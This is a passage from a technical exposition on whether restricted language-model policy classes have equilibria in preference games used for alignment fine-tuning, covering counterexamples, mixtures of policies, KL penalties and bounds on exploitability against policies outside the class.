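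*What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) uses almost the same payoff, sin(x + y), to show that smooth games can lack an equilibrium. One player chooses x to make the payoff small, and the other chooses y to make it large. At an equilibrium, the payoff's slopes in x and y would both have to be zero. But at every such point the payoff is at a peak in both x and y or a trough in both, so one player can gain by moving.

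The circle is also the edge of the disc in the disc game from *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019), where the players pick points v and w in a disc and the payoff is v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. Three points spaced evenly around the centre reproduce rock, paper, scissors, and the centre ties with every point. *Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) shows that a change of coordinates turns essentially any symmetric zero-sum game into a sum of disc games, either exactly or to any desired accuracy.

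The example extends beyond rock, paper, scissors. If the unregularised equilibrium gives every answer a positive probability and preferences are not all ties, there is a small circle of policies around the equilibrium on which the win rate again depends on the sine of the angle between the two players' policies. Restricting policies to this circle therefore also leaves no equilibrium.

An equilibrium does exist if θ is restricted to the arc of the circle from 0 to 90 degrees, because the policy at 90 degrees is ahead of every other policy and beats them all. This arc is not convex, so convexity is sufficient for existence but not necessary. The same argument works for any arc of up to 180 degrees. Enlarging a class can eliminate its equilibrium. An arc longer than 180 degrees has none, because the policy at the far end loses to policies near the start, and every other policy loses to one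 slightly ahead of it.

### A KL penalty need not help

In a class that is not convex, a KL penalty may have no effect at all. Let the reference policy be uniform, and replace the circle with the curve of all policies whose KL divergence from it is exactly 0.2. This is a slightly rounded triangle around the centre, with policies such as (0.64, 0.18, 0.18). Both players now pay the same penalty whatever they choose, so the two penalties cancel:

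P_β(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − 0.2β + 0.2β = P(π ≻ π').

The game on this curve is therefore the same for every β. Each policy still loses at least 58% of the time to the policy a quarter turn ahead, so no value of β creates an equilibrium.

This example needs a class that excludes the reference policy. Fine-tuning starts from π_ref, so in practice the class normally includes it. But including π_ref does not guarantee an equilibrium either, as a very small language model shows. It writes two tokens, each H or T, and gives H the same probability q in both positions. Suppose people treat TT as rock, one of each as paper and HH as scissors. The policy is then

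((1 − q)², 2q(1 − q), q²).

The reference policy is q = 1/2, or (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). This is a log-linear class with the number of H's as its feature, if the scores also include the fixed term log π_ref(y). The win rate of q against q' is

1/2 + (q − q')(2 − 3q − 3q' + 6qq')/2.

When q and q' are close, the second bracket is at least about 1/2, so without a penalty a slightly higher q wins more than half the time. Only q = 1 has no higher q to lose to, but it always plays scissors and so loses every time to q = 0, which always plays rock. Every policy in the class therefore loses to another, so the class has no equilibrium. For example, q = 1/3 loses to q = 2/3, which loses to q = 1, which loses to q = 0, which loses to q = 1/3.

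Here a penalty helps only if it is strong enough. At an equilibrium the payoff must have zero slope, which requires

1 − 3q + 3q² = 2β log(q/(1 − q)).

At β = 0.1 the only solution is q ≈ 0.992, where the policy writes HH 98.5% of the time. Always playing rock scores 0.98 against this policy even after the penalties, so there is still no equilibrium. At β = 0.2 there is an equilibrium at q ≈ 0.75. For β ≥ 3/8, the payoff is concave in q whatever the opponent does, and the original existence proof works with q in place of the policy.

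The example also shows that a class can be convex in next-token probabilities without being convex in the probabilities of whole answers. The possible values of q form a convex and compact set, so averaging the next-token probabilities of two policies in the class gives another policy in the class. But averaging always-HH and always-TT over whole answers gives a policy that writes HH and TT half the time each, which no single q can do. Swamy and colleagues state their assumption for rules that map states to action probabilities, but their step from a distribution over policies to a single policy requires the class to be convex in the probabilities of whole sequences.

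Jin and colleagues prove that a weaker kind of solution, the global minimax point, exists for any continuous payoff on compact sets. It is the best choice for a player whose opponent sees it and responds. In the two-token model without a penalty, this point is q = 1/3, which scores at least 4/9 against every policy in the class but loses to q = 2/3 with probability 5/9. The player who moves second therefore has an advantage, whereas at an equilibrium the order would not matter.

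*DUEL* (2026), a paper on self-play for multimodal reasoning, uses a 1950 theorem of Glicksberg, which guarantees an equilibrium when the parameter sets are compact and the payoff is continuous. The equilibrium is in mixed strategies, so each player may draw its parameters at random. But *DUEL* also equates the maximum of the minimum with the minimum of the maximum over single parameter settings, which the theorem doesn't establish. This equality fails in the two-token model, where the two values are 4/9 and 5/9.

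### When the class contains the full-space equilibrium

Realisability is the assumption that the restricted class contains π*, the equilibrium of the regularised game over all policies. Under this assumption, π* is also a restricted equilibrium, because no policy scores more than 1/2 against π*.

π* is also the only restricted equilibrium. Suppose π₁ is a restricted equilibrium too. It must score at least 1/2 against every policy in the class, including π*. But by the earlier formula for how much a deviation lowers the score, π₁ scores only 1/2 − β KL(π₁, π*) against π*, so the divergence must be zero and π₁ = π*. The proof doesn't use convexity, and it holds for any set of policies that contains π*. The policy is unique, but many settings of a network's parameters may produce it.

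With no penalty, π* is still a restricted equilibrium but may not be the only one. For example, if the class is the 90-degree arc from the circle example plus the uniform policy, the uniform policy is an equilibrium because it ties with everything. The policy at the end of the arc is also an equilibrium because it beats the rest of the arc and ties with the uniform policy.

By the fixed-point equation, realisability requires the class to contain the policy obtained by adding each answer's equilibrium win rate, divided by β, to its reference log-probability and then normalising. For a log-linear class that includes π_ref, the win rates must therefore be a linear function of the features plus a constant for each prompt, with the same weights for every prompt.

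### Existence in other games between networks

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) show a similar dependence on realisability. In a GAN, a generator produces artificial data, such as images, and a discriminator is trained to distinguish these data from real data. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, show that several standard versions have an equilibrium if some generator in the class reproduces the real data distribution exactly, but can lack one if no generator does.

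In one of their cases, each data point is a single number. The real data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation above 1. The generator also produces a normal distribution, with any mean but a standard deviation of at most 1. The discriminator gives each number x a score D(x), where the slope of D stays between -1 and 1. Its payoff is the average score of the real data minus that of the generated data.

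An equilibrium would have to use the generator with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, because it is the closest to the real data. Since the real data are more spread out, the best discriminator against this generator is D(x) = |x|, up to a constant. But the generator can then reduce the payoff without limit by moving its mean further from zero, so there is no equilibrium.

If the real data have a standard deviation below 1 and the generator's must be at least 1, the best discriminator is −|x|. The generator's best response is to keep its output as close to zero as it can, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that this game has an equilibrium, although no generator matches the data. So a lack of realisability does not settle whether an equilibrium exists.

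They also tested larger networks by training three standard types of GAN on two image datasets for 200,000 generator steps, then freezing the discriminator and training the generator for 10,000 more. In all six cases the generator's objective improved rapidly while its images got worse, so the trained pairs were not equilibria. One can run a similar check in the preference game by freezing one copy of the policy and training another against it. If the trained copy's regularised payoff rises above 1/2, the original policy was not an equilibrium.

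There is probably no efficient general test for whether an equilibrium exists. In *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) give a simple game without one. One player picks x between 0 and 1 to make (x − y)² small, and the other picks y in the same range to make it large. The first player always wants to match y, while the second always wants to move to the end further from x. The same paper proves that deciding whether even an approximate equilibrium exists is NP-hard, for smooth functions and a fixed error. Preference games have extra structure because their win rates are linear in answer probabilities, so this worst-case result does not show that they are equally hard.

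### Implications for large networks

The circle and the constant-KL curve are contrived to go around the equilibrium without containing it. The two-token model is closer to practice because it uses the same parameter in both positions, but a real network can distinguish the positions. These examples refute the claim that every compact, smoothly parametrised class has an equilibrium, but they don't show that the class of any particular large network lacks one.

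A large network may also come close enough to the full-space equilibrium that exact existence matters little. Suppose there is no penalty and the class contains a policy that would match the full-space equilibrium if at most a fraction δ of its probability were moved, averaged over prompts. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so this policy has a win rate of at least 1/2 − δ against every opponent. If δ is 0.01, no opponent beats it more than 51% of the time, even if the class has no exact equilibrium. However, δ is unknown for real language models.

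*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) notes that an equilibrium may not exist when neural networks represent the strategies. It proves that gradient training still finds an approximate equilibrium with high probability for very wide two-layer networks, provided the payoff has a suitable convex structure in the networks' outputs. The required width grows with the cube of the number of training examples, which makes the outputs on those examples flexible enough for training to use the convex structure. The theorem does not cover language models, which have many layers and are far narrower relative to their training data.

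Another way to prove existence uses gradients instead of a convex policy class. If the parameters range over a convex and compact set, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a point that a continuous gradient update, projected back onto the set, leaves unchanged. This point is an equilibrium if the game satisfies gradient domination, meaning that any policy that no small change can improve is already a best response. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) uses a similar argument for games with many steps, but leaves function approximation, which includes neural networks, to future work. The two-token model without a penalty lacks this property, because at q = 1 no small change helps, but switching to q = 0 wins every time.

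## Can a mixture of policies or a larger network restore an equilibrium?

A mixture of policies restores an equilibrium whenever the class is compact. A player using a mixture picks one policy from the class at random and answers with it. A single larger network can also restore an equilibrium if it reproduces the mixture's answers. But the main theorem's guarantee for such a network holds only against much smaller networks, and its proof does not cover models that write one token at a time.

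### Randomising over policies

Suppose a player uses policy π₁ with probability λ₁, π₂ with probability λ₂, and so on. Its answers follow the distribution

π̄(y|x) = Σ_i λ_i π_i(y|x).

The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the class, the smallest convex set that contains it. With finitely many prompts and answers, the hull of a compact class is also compact. The earlier existence proof therefore applies to the hull, even if the original class is not convex.

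The circle of policies around the uniform policy has no equilibrium because every policy on it loses to the one a quarter turn ahead. At radius 0.4, the circle contains (0.66, 0.17, 0.17) and, directly opposite, (0.01, 0.50, 0.50). Choosing between them with a fair coin gives the uniform policy, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Against any opponent, the sine terms in the two win rates cancel, so the mixture wins exactly half the time. The convex hull of the circle is the whole disc, and its only equilibrium is the centre, which an equal mixture of any two opposite policies gives.

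The result of the coin toss has to stay hidden until the opponent has chosen a policy, because an opponent who knows which policy was drawn can play the policy a quarter turn ahead of it and win 64% of the time.

Mixing also restores an equilibrium in the two-token model, where a policy writes H with the same probability q in both positions. If q is chosen to be 0.211 or 0.789 with equal probability, the policy produces HH, TT, or one H and one T, each a third of the time. This is the equilibrium of rock, paper, scissors, which no single q can produce.

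With a KL penalty, the result depends on whether a mixture is penalized for the divergence of its overall answer distribution, KL(π̄, π_ref), or for the average divergence of its component policies. The first penalty is never larger than the second, because KL is convex. On the curve where every policy has a divergence of 0.2 from the uniform reference, a mixture that averages to the uniform policy has no penalty under the first rule and a penalty of 0.2β under the second. An equilibrium exists either way, because the first rule makes the payoff concave in π̄, as in the original proof, and the second makes it linear in the weights λ.

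### The von Neumann winner of a policy class

Dudík and colleagues define their von Neumann winner by treating each policy in the class as one move in a larger game. The entry M(π, π') in the payoff table is the average score of π against π' over all contexts, where a win counts +1 and a loss −1. A von Neumann winner is a probability distribution W over the class such that

Σ_π W(π) M(π, π') ≥ 0 for every π' in the class.

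Swapping the two policies changes the sign of the payoff, so the game is symmetric. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then guarantees that any finite class has a mixture of policies that no policy in the class beats on average, even if every individual policy loses to another.

A von Neumann winner also remains one when copies of a policy are added, because it already ties with or beats the original. This matters for networks, where many parameter settings represent the same policy. Dudík and colleagues point out that adding copies of an option can, by contrast, change which option has the best average record against the rest.

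Later papers use the term "von Neumann winner" differently. Tiapkin and colleagues use it for the equilibrium over all policies. The two uses agree in the full policy space, because a mixture of policies is itself a policy. In a restricted class, the winner may be a mixture that no single policy in the class can reproduce.

The hull of a class is usually still smaller than the full policy space, because a mixture has the same weights for every prompt. If one policy is better at medical questions and another at programming, a mixture can use each half the time, but it cannot use the better policy for each question.

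Dudík and colleagues also give two algorithms that find an approximate winner from data. One returns a mixture of at most C·K⁸/ε⁴ policies, where C is a constant, K is the number of possible actions and ε is the permitted error in the score. This bound does not grow with the size of the policy class, but with 10 actions and ε = 0.1 it is 10¹²·C. For a language model, each possible text is an action, so K is too large for the bound to be useful.

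### How many policies a mixture needs

Much smaller mixtures exist, even if they are hard to find. Suppose the class has a million policies and W is a von Neumann winner. Draw n policies at random from W and give them equal weight. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that their average win rate against a given opponent falls more than ε below that of W is at most exp(−2nε²). For ε = 0.05 and n = 2,800, this bound is less than one in a million. The chances for all million opponents therefore sum to less than 1, so at least one such draw scores 0.45 or more against every policy in the class.

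Gidel and colleagues extend this argument to networks in three steps, which together show that one large network can be an approximate equilibrium.

1. An equilibrium exists in the convex hull of the class, by the same argument as before.
2. A small mixture comes within ε of that equilibrium. A network class has infinitely many opponents, so the proof checks a fine grid of parameter settings and uses the smoothness of the payoff to cover the gaps.
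3. One wider network can represent the small mixture.

For networks with p parameters, each of size at most R, the second step needs at most about

(4D²p/ε²) log(4LR√p/ε)

components. Here D is the largest difference a player's choice can make to the payoff, and L limits how fast the payoff changes with the parameters. For fixed p, the bound grows like (1/ε²) log(1/ε). But p is one of the constants, and for a language model it is enormous. With 7 billion parameters, D = 1, LR = 100 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives about 2 × 10¹⁴ models. This is only an upper limit, and the circle needs two.

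The second step also assumes that the payoff is linear in each player's mixture, which fails when the KL penalty applies to the mixture's overall answers. Penalising each component separately and averaging the penalties by weight makes the payoff linear in the weights, so the sampling argument applies to that game. A single policy that reproduces the resulting mixture has a penalty no larger than the components' average, and therefore still scores at least 1/2 − ε against every policy in the class. D then has to include the differences in penalty as well as in win rate.

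### The limited-capacity minimax theorem

The third step depends on what a network produces. If it produces a function, such as the score that a GAN's discriminator gives to an image, a larger network with K times as many parameters can compute the exact average of K networks. It places them side by side, with their last-layer weights divided by K, and adds their outputs.

If the network produces a probability distribution, adding outputs does not give a mixture. Averaging a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog gives a blur, whereas an equal mixture shows each half the time. Gidel and colleagues solve this for generators that turn one random number z, drawn evenly between 0 and 1, into an output. They divide the interval into K equal pieces and build a larger network that behaves like the first generator when z falls in the first piece, like the second when z falls in the second, and so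 on. Their networks use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers by zero, so the output is continuous in z. The larger network therefore uses steep ramps instead of jumps between pieces, which changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most 1/R.

Combining the three steps gives the final theorem. For a symmetric game between such generators, it implies that some network with p parameters scores at least 1/2 − ε, less a small error from the ramps, against every network with p_ε parameters, where

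p_ε = (ε/2D) √(p / log(4LR√p/ε)) − 6.

The guarantee covers only these smaller opponents, which Gidel and colleagues call subnetworks. They note that it is vacuous when ε√p is below 1. The other terms in the formula raise that threshold. With ε = 0.05, D = 1 and LR = 100, a network needs about 1.3 million parameters before the guarantee covers even an opponent with one parameter.

The size of the opponents covered by the guarantee, p_ε, grows only roughly with the square root of the generator's size, p. With the same constants, a generator with 7 billion parameters has a guarantee against opponents with about 460 parameters. The proof also limits the opponents' weights to R p_ε/p, a range about 15 million times narrower than the generator's own. The theorem therefore does not show that a 7-billion-parameter class has an approximate equilibrium among its own members. To replace a mixture in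 the hull with a single network, the proof makes that network larger than its opponents, and the enlarged class may contain new policies that beat it.

Gidel and colleagues also trained single networks on Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players divide equal armies among battlefields and the larger force wins each one. They used three battlefields and a smoothed payoff. Each network had four hidden layers of 16 units, about 1,100 parameters in total, and turned 16 random numbers into a division of the army. Across 40 runs, the amount an opponent could gain by playing a best response fell during gradient training. The networks learned to avoid both splitting the army evenly and placing almost all of it on one battlefield, since an opponent can beat either by concentrating on two.

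This is evidence that one small network can learn to mix well, but it does not test the theorem. At ε = 0.05, the theorem gives no guarantee for a network of this size. The theorem also does not cover 16 random inputs or show that training will find the equilibrium. The best responses came from gradient ascent, which may have missed stronger ones.

### Mixing one token at a time

The construction with one random number does not directly apply to a language model, because Gidel and colleagues' generators receive all their randomness at the start, while a language model samples each token from the probabilities it has just computed.

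One way to bring the two closer is to give the language model a random label before it answers and train it to follow a different policy for each label. The network then has to hold several policies, but the label determines which one it uses for the whole answer. Gidel and colleagues mention a similar design in AlphaStar, whose StarCraft II policy depended on a randomly drawn opening plan.

Without a label, the model must infer from the text so far which policy it is following. The next-token rule given earlier averages the policies' predictions with weights w_i, here proportional to λ_i π_i(y_<j | x). This rule comes from dividing the mixture's probability of the text including the next token by its probability of the text so far. By Bayes' rule, w_i is the probability that policy i is generating the response, given the text so far. After each token, every weight is multiplied by the probability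 its policy gave to that token, and the weights are rescaled to sum to one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) uses the same rule for poker, where a strategy's weight depends on how likely its own choices were to lead to the current position.

In the two-token model, the mixture of q = 0.211 and q = 0.789 starts with equal weights, so the first token is H half the time. If it is H, the weight of the second policy rises to 0.789, and the next token is H with probability 0.789² + 0.211² = 2/3. If the first token is T, that probability is 1/3. A model that can set the probability of H separately after H and after T can reproduce the mixture exactly.

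Keeping the weights fixed at one half gives a different policy, which writes H half the time in each position, whatever came first. It therefore answers rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Always playing scissors beats it 62.5% of the time.

With real policies, a single network has to reproduce every component and track their mixture weights. Tracking matters most near the start of an answer. If one policy gives every token a 10% higher probability than another does, the odds in its favour grow 117-fold over 50 tokens. After that, the network can mostly reproduce that policy alone.

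Small transformers can do this kind of tracking. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024) studies networks trained on text from simple sources with hidden states, and finds that their internal activations encode the probabilities an ideal observer would give to each state. In a mixture, the hidden state is which policy is writing. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) discusses a source that picks one of two biased coins and then keeps tossing it, so the next toss becomes easier to predict as the text gets longer. This is almost the same case as the two-token model. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) constructs a transformer whose attention weights estimate the weights of a mixture from the context. These sources are far simpler than a set of language models, so the most computationally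 demanding part, computing every component's next-token probabilities, remains untested.

Averaging the predictions is also difficult for a standard output layer. The layer's log-probabilities are linear in the network's last vector, up to a normalizing constant, but the logarithm of an average of distributions is not. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proposes an output layer that computes several next-token distributions and averages them with context-dependent weights, as the mixture rule requires. The standard layer may still approximate the average well.

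### Training one network to imitate a mixture

Training can set the weights, so developers do not have to program them by hand. Heinrich and Silver's neural fictitious self-play trains one network to find best responses and a second to imitate the average of all past best responses. The second network learns from a random sample of past play. For a language model, the equivalent is to pick a component of the mixture at random, let it write a whole answer, and train a new network to predict such answers token by token. This training minimises KL(π̄, π_θ), which is zero only when the new network reproduces the mixture.

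In Leduc poker, a small poker game used in research, this method approached an equilibrium, and larger networks did better. When the second network learned only from a sliding window of recent play, training diverged.

Training a new network to imitate the mixture helps only if that network can represent policies that the old class could not. In the two-token model, the best imitation that uses a single q is q = 1/2, which scissors beats 62.5% of the time. Adding a parameter that lets the second token depend on the first removes the problem. For language models, nobody knows how much larger the new network would have to be.

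Averaging parameters takes fewer computing resources, but it does not average the policies themselves. Munos and colleagues use a moving average of past parameters as an opponent in one of their algorithms, and cite work suggesting that it may be a reasonable approximation to the mixture. The approximation can fail badly when the policies are far apart. On the circle, averaging the angles of two opposite policies gives a policy a quarter turn from both, whereas their equal mixture is the uniform policy at the centre.

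### The cost of keeping several models

A developer could serve the mixture itself instead of imitating it. However, *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) and *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) both argue that serving the average of a whole training run would take prohibitive storage and computation.

The objection is stronger for storage than for computation. To sample from a mixture, the server picks one model at random and runs only that model, so an answer takes no more computation than before. But every model has to be kept ready, and requests that a single model could have processed together are split among many. The KL penalty on the mixture also requires the exact probability of an answer, and computing it means running every model. Each model needs its own safety testing too, since any of them could answer a user.

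Adapters reduce the storage a mixture needs. The rank-16 adapters described earlier are so small that 128 of them take up no more space than the matrix they modify. A mixture of a few adapters on one shared model is therefore practical, unlike a mixture of thousands of fully trained models.

Most research has instead looked for algorithms whose final policy converges. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) gives a general way to turn the average strategy of one learning process into the current strategy of another, for a large family of games. This removes the need to store past policies when the policy is a table of probabilities, but a network would still have to represent the average, which is the original difficulty. Wang and colleagues likewise assume a convex and compact set of strategies in their convergence theory.

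## What does a restricted equilibrium guarantee against policies outside the class?

A restricted equilibrium guarantees only that no policy in its class beats it more than half the time. A policy outside the class may do much better. For example, if the class contains only the policy that always plays rock, that policy is a restricted equilibrium, and always playing paper beats it every time. How much a policy outside the class can gain depends on how closely the class can approximate the best replies to the equilibrium.

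### Two sets of opponents

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* notes that an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy. This holds for an equilibrium over all policies, but a restricted equilibrium has that guarantee only against policies in its class.

Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, separate the two guarantees using regret, the total amount by which an opponent outperforms a learner over many rounds. In policy regret, the opponent must use one policy from a given class throughout, while in best-response regret it can choose the best distribution over answers for each prompt. A learner can always keep policy regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds. Doing the same for best-response regret requires realisability, which here means the true preference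 probabilities belong to a known class of functions.

Their algorithm restricts the preference model but not the policy, since it chooses a new distribution over answers for each prompt. With K possible answers, T rounds and N candidate preference functions, its best-response regret is of order √(KT log N). This bound is strong for ten answers but has no practical value for the 10⁵¹ possible answers of a language model.

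A KL penalty also weakens the guarantee on win rates, even when every policy is allowed. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that the regularised equilibrium wins at least half the time against any policy only if the KL terms are negligible. In the earlier rock, paper, scissors game with β = 1 and reference policy (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), always playing paper is a bad deviation in the regularised game because of its large KL penalty, but it still beats the equilibrium 63% of the time.

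### A bound from approximation

Suppose there is no penalty. Let π_R be a restricted equilibrium and μ any policy, inside the class or not. Suppose also that some policy π' in the class is within ε of μ in average L1 distance:

Σ_x ρ(x) Σ_y |μ(y|x) − π'(y|x)| ≤ ε.

This distance is 0 for identical policies and 2 for policies that never give the same answer. Because the win rate is linear in the opponent's policy,

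P(π_R ≻ μ) = P(π_R ≻ π') + Σ_x ρ(x) Σ_y [μ(y|x) − π'(y|x)] P(π_R ≻ y | x).

The first term is at least 1/2, because π' is in the class. In the second term, the differences μ − π' sum to zero for each prompt, so subtracting 1/2 from every win probability leaves the total unchanged. The win probabilities then lie between −1/2 and 1/2, so the second term is at least −ε/2. Therefore

P(π_R ≻ μ) ≥ 1/2 − ε/2.

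If every policy is within ε of some member of the class, this bound holds against all opponents.

The loss can be as large as the bound allows. Suppose the class contains two policies, one that always plays rock and one that plays paper or scissors with equal probability. Each wins half the time against the other, so always playing rock is a restricted equilibrium. An opponent that plays paper 60% of the time and scissors 40% is at distance 0.2 from the second policy, and rock beats it 40% of the time.

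The bound is tighter when preferences are milder. If every preference probability is within m of 1/2, the same argument limits the loss to mε. For example, with ε = 0.5 and no preference stronger than 70 to 30 (m = 0.2), π_R wins at least 40% of the time, compared with at least 25% under the general bound.

For a guarantee against all policies, it is enough for the class to contain a good approximation to one best response to π_R, since no policy does better against π_R than a best response. Without a penalty, a best response can give a single answer to each prompt, the one that wins most often against π_R.

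Even this condition is stronger than necessary, because only the win rate matters. Within the class, the best reply to π_R wins exactly half the time, since π_R ties with itself and nothing in the class does better. The exploitability of π_R over all policies is therefore the win rate of an unrestricted best response minus that of the best reply in the class. In the earlier log-linear class where paper's probability never exceeds 1/3, every policy is at an L1 distance of at least 4/3 from always playing paper, so the L1 bound guarantees nothing. But the class contains the uniform policy, which ties with every opponent, so its exploitability is zero.

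### The same question with a KL penalty

With a penalty, the loss has an exact formula. Let ν be the best response to π_R over all policies. The substitution that solved the fixed-point equation earlier also gives, for every policy π,

P_β(π ≻ π_R) = P_β(ν ≻ π_R) − β KL(π, ν).

A policy in the class therefore does better against π_R the smaller its KL divergence from ν, so π_R is a restricted equilibrium exactly when no policy in the class has a smaller divergence than π_R. Setting π = π_R shows that the exploitability of π_R over all policies is β KL(π_R, ν).

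Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid this loss in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* by assuming that their finite policy class contains π_ref, the full-space equilibrium π* and the result of an exact mirror-descent step from every member that is not already very close to π*. They define the duality gap over this class for one algorithm and over all policies with the same support as π_ref for another.

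When the class contains π*, a small gap within the class limits the gap outside it. Suppose a policy π in the class has exploitability g against the class. Since π* is one of the opponents, β KL(π, π*) ≤ g. For any opponent μ,

P_β(μ ≻ π) − 1/2 = A + β KL(π, π*) − β KL(μ, π*),

where A = Σ_x ρ(x) Σ_y Σ_y' [μ(y|x) − π*(y|x)] [π(y'|x) − π*(y'|x)] P(y ≻ y' | x).

On each prompt, A's contribution is at most half the product of the L1 distances of μ and π from π*. Tiapkin and colleagues use the same estimate in their convergence proof. Pinsker's inequality says that a squared L1 distance is at most twice the KL divergence. Choosing the worst possible distance for μ then gives

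exploitability over all policies ≤ (1 + 1/(4β²)) g.

At β = 0.1 the factor is 26, so a policy with an exploitability of 0.001 within the class has an exploitability of at most 0.026 overall. Nan and colleagues fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with β no larger than 0.0025, which makes the factor at least 40,000 and the bound of little use.

### Why nobody knows ε for a language model

Computing ε directly would require finding the network closest to each possible opponent. Considering only best responses reduces the number of opponents, but still requires finding the strongest answer to every prompt among an enormous number of texts. Training a rival against a frozen copy of the policy, as described earlier, gives only a lower bound on exploitability. Even if the rival wins only half of the comparisons, a stronger one may exist.

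In the regularised game, there is a formula that avoids the search for a best response:

exploitability(π_R) = β KL(π_R, π_ref) + β Σ_x ρ(x) log Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(P(y ≻ π_R | x)/β) − 1/2.

Estimating the inner sum by sampling answers from π_ref can give a value that is far too low if the sample misses a single rare but strong answer. An answer that always wins has e^(1/β) times the weight of one that always loses, which is about 10¹⁷⁴ times at β = 0.0025.

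### Two prompts that share one parameter

Shared parameters can cause a loss even when an equilibrium exists. Suppose there are two prompts and two possible answers, a and b. People prefer a to b 90% of the time on prompt 1, and b to a 60% of the time on prompt 2. The policy has one parameter p, the probability of answering a, which is the same on both prompts.

Against an opponent with parameter q, the policy wins with probability 1/2 + 0.4(p − q) on prompt 1 and 1/2 − 0.1(p − q) on prompt 2. If the prompts have shares ρ₁ and ρ₂, the overall win rate is

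1/2 + (0.4ρ₁ − 0.1ρ₂)(p − q).

The only equilibrium is p = 1 when the first bracket is positive, because a higher p then always wins more, and p = 0 when the bracket is negative. The equilibrium switches when prompt 1 makes up 20% of the total. The best policy outside the class answers a on prompt 1 and b on prompt 2.

| Share of prompt 1 | Restricted equilibrium | Win rate against the best outside policy |
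|---|---|---|
| 10% | p = 0 | 46% |
| 20% | every p | 42% |
| 50% | p = 1 | 45% |
| 90% | p = 1 | 49% |

With equal shares, the outside policy is at distance 1 from every policy in the class, so the L1 bound guarantees only that the win rate is at least 0. The actual win rate is 45% because the two policies tie on prompt 1 and the preference on prompt 2 is mild.

A KL penalty makes the switch gradual. With a uniform reference policy, the equilibrium is p = σ((0.4ρ₁ − 0.1ρ₂)/β). At β = 0.1 and equal shares, the policy gives answer a with probability 82% on both prompts. Without the restriction, the probability would be 98% on prompt 1 and 27% on prompt 2. The exploitability of the restricted equilibrium over all policies is 0.046, close to the 0.05 without a penalty.

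### Dependence on the prompt distribution

The equilibrium answer to one prompt here depends on how common the other prompt is, unlike in the full policy space. Adding more copies of prompt 1 to the training set can reverse the answer to prompt 2 even when preferences stay the same.

The guarantee can also fail within the class if the mix of prompts changes after training. Suppose training uses equal shares and finds p = 1, but prompt 1 makes up only 10% of users' prompts. The trained policy then wins 45% of the time against p = 0, which is in the class. The same holds for the von Neumann winner that Dudík and colleagues define, since its payoffs are also averages over contexts.

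Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, has a related problem because its result depends on which pairs of answers are compared. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three answers whose rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, starting from θ = 0. If most of the data compare the first answer with the third, DPO raises θ. The second answer, which has the highest reward, becomes the least likely, and the expected reward falls below its starting value. This happens even with unlimited data that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

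The preference game avoids this particular failure if the preference probabilities are known, because those probabilities do not depend on how often each pair appears in the data. Against the uniform starting policy, the second answer wins 70% of the time and the first 50%, so the game lowers θ. But the game weights prompts by their frequency, so it has no similar protection against a change in the mix of prompts.

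### Losses hidden in the average

With equal shares, p = 1 beats p = 0 in 65% of comparisons, the average of 90% on prompt 1 and 40% on prompt 2. The loss can be much worse on a rare prompt. If prompt 2 has a 1% share and everyone prefers b there, the equilibrium is still p = 1. Against the policy that answers each prompt best, it loses every comparison on prompt 2, yet its overall win rate is 49.5%.

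A guarantee against all policies limits how common such losses can be. An unrestricted opponent can choose its best answer on each prompt separately, so in the unregularised game the overall exploitability is the average of the exploitabilities on individual prompts, none of which is negative. If the average is 0.01, some answer can beat the policy more than 60% of the time on at most 10% of prompts. A guarantee within the class gives no such limit, because an opponent in the class may be unable to exploit the policy on one prompt without losing on another.

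*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) defines the duality gap separately for each prompt. Its method constructs a policy for each prompt from the reference policy and an imperfect preference model, so it does not have to trade off performance between prompts. However, it cannot approximate the equilibrium well if the preference model has large errors or the reference policy covers the possible answers poorly.

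### When log-linear policies lose nothing

As noted earlier, a log-linear class that includes π_ref contains the full-space equilibrium only if win rates against that equilibrium are linear in the features. One kind of preference guarantees this. Take a single prompt and suppose that

P(y ≻ y') = 1/2 + φ(y)ᵀ W φ(y'),

where φ(y) is a vector of features and W is an antisymmetric matrix, meaning Wᵀ = −W. Antisymmetry makes the probabilities for the two orders of a pair sum to one. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, study a family of models that includes this one.

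Let φ̄ = Σ_y π*(y) φ(y) be the average features of the equilibrium's answers. The win rate of an answer against the equilibrium is 1/2 + φ(y)ᵀ W φ̄, which is linear in φ(y). Substituting it into the fixed-point equation gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(θ*·φ(y)), with θ* = W φ̄ / β.

A class that contains every policy proportional to π_ref(y) exp(θ·φ(y)) therefore has π* as its only restricted equilibrium, and the restriction does not weaken the guarantee against policies outside the class.

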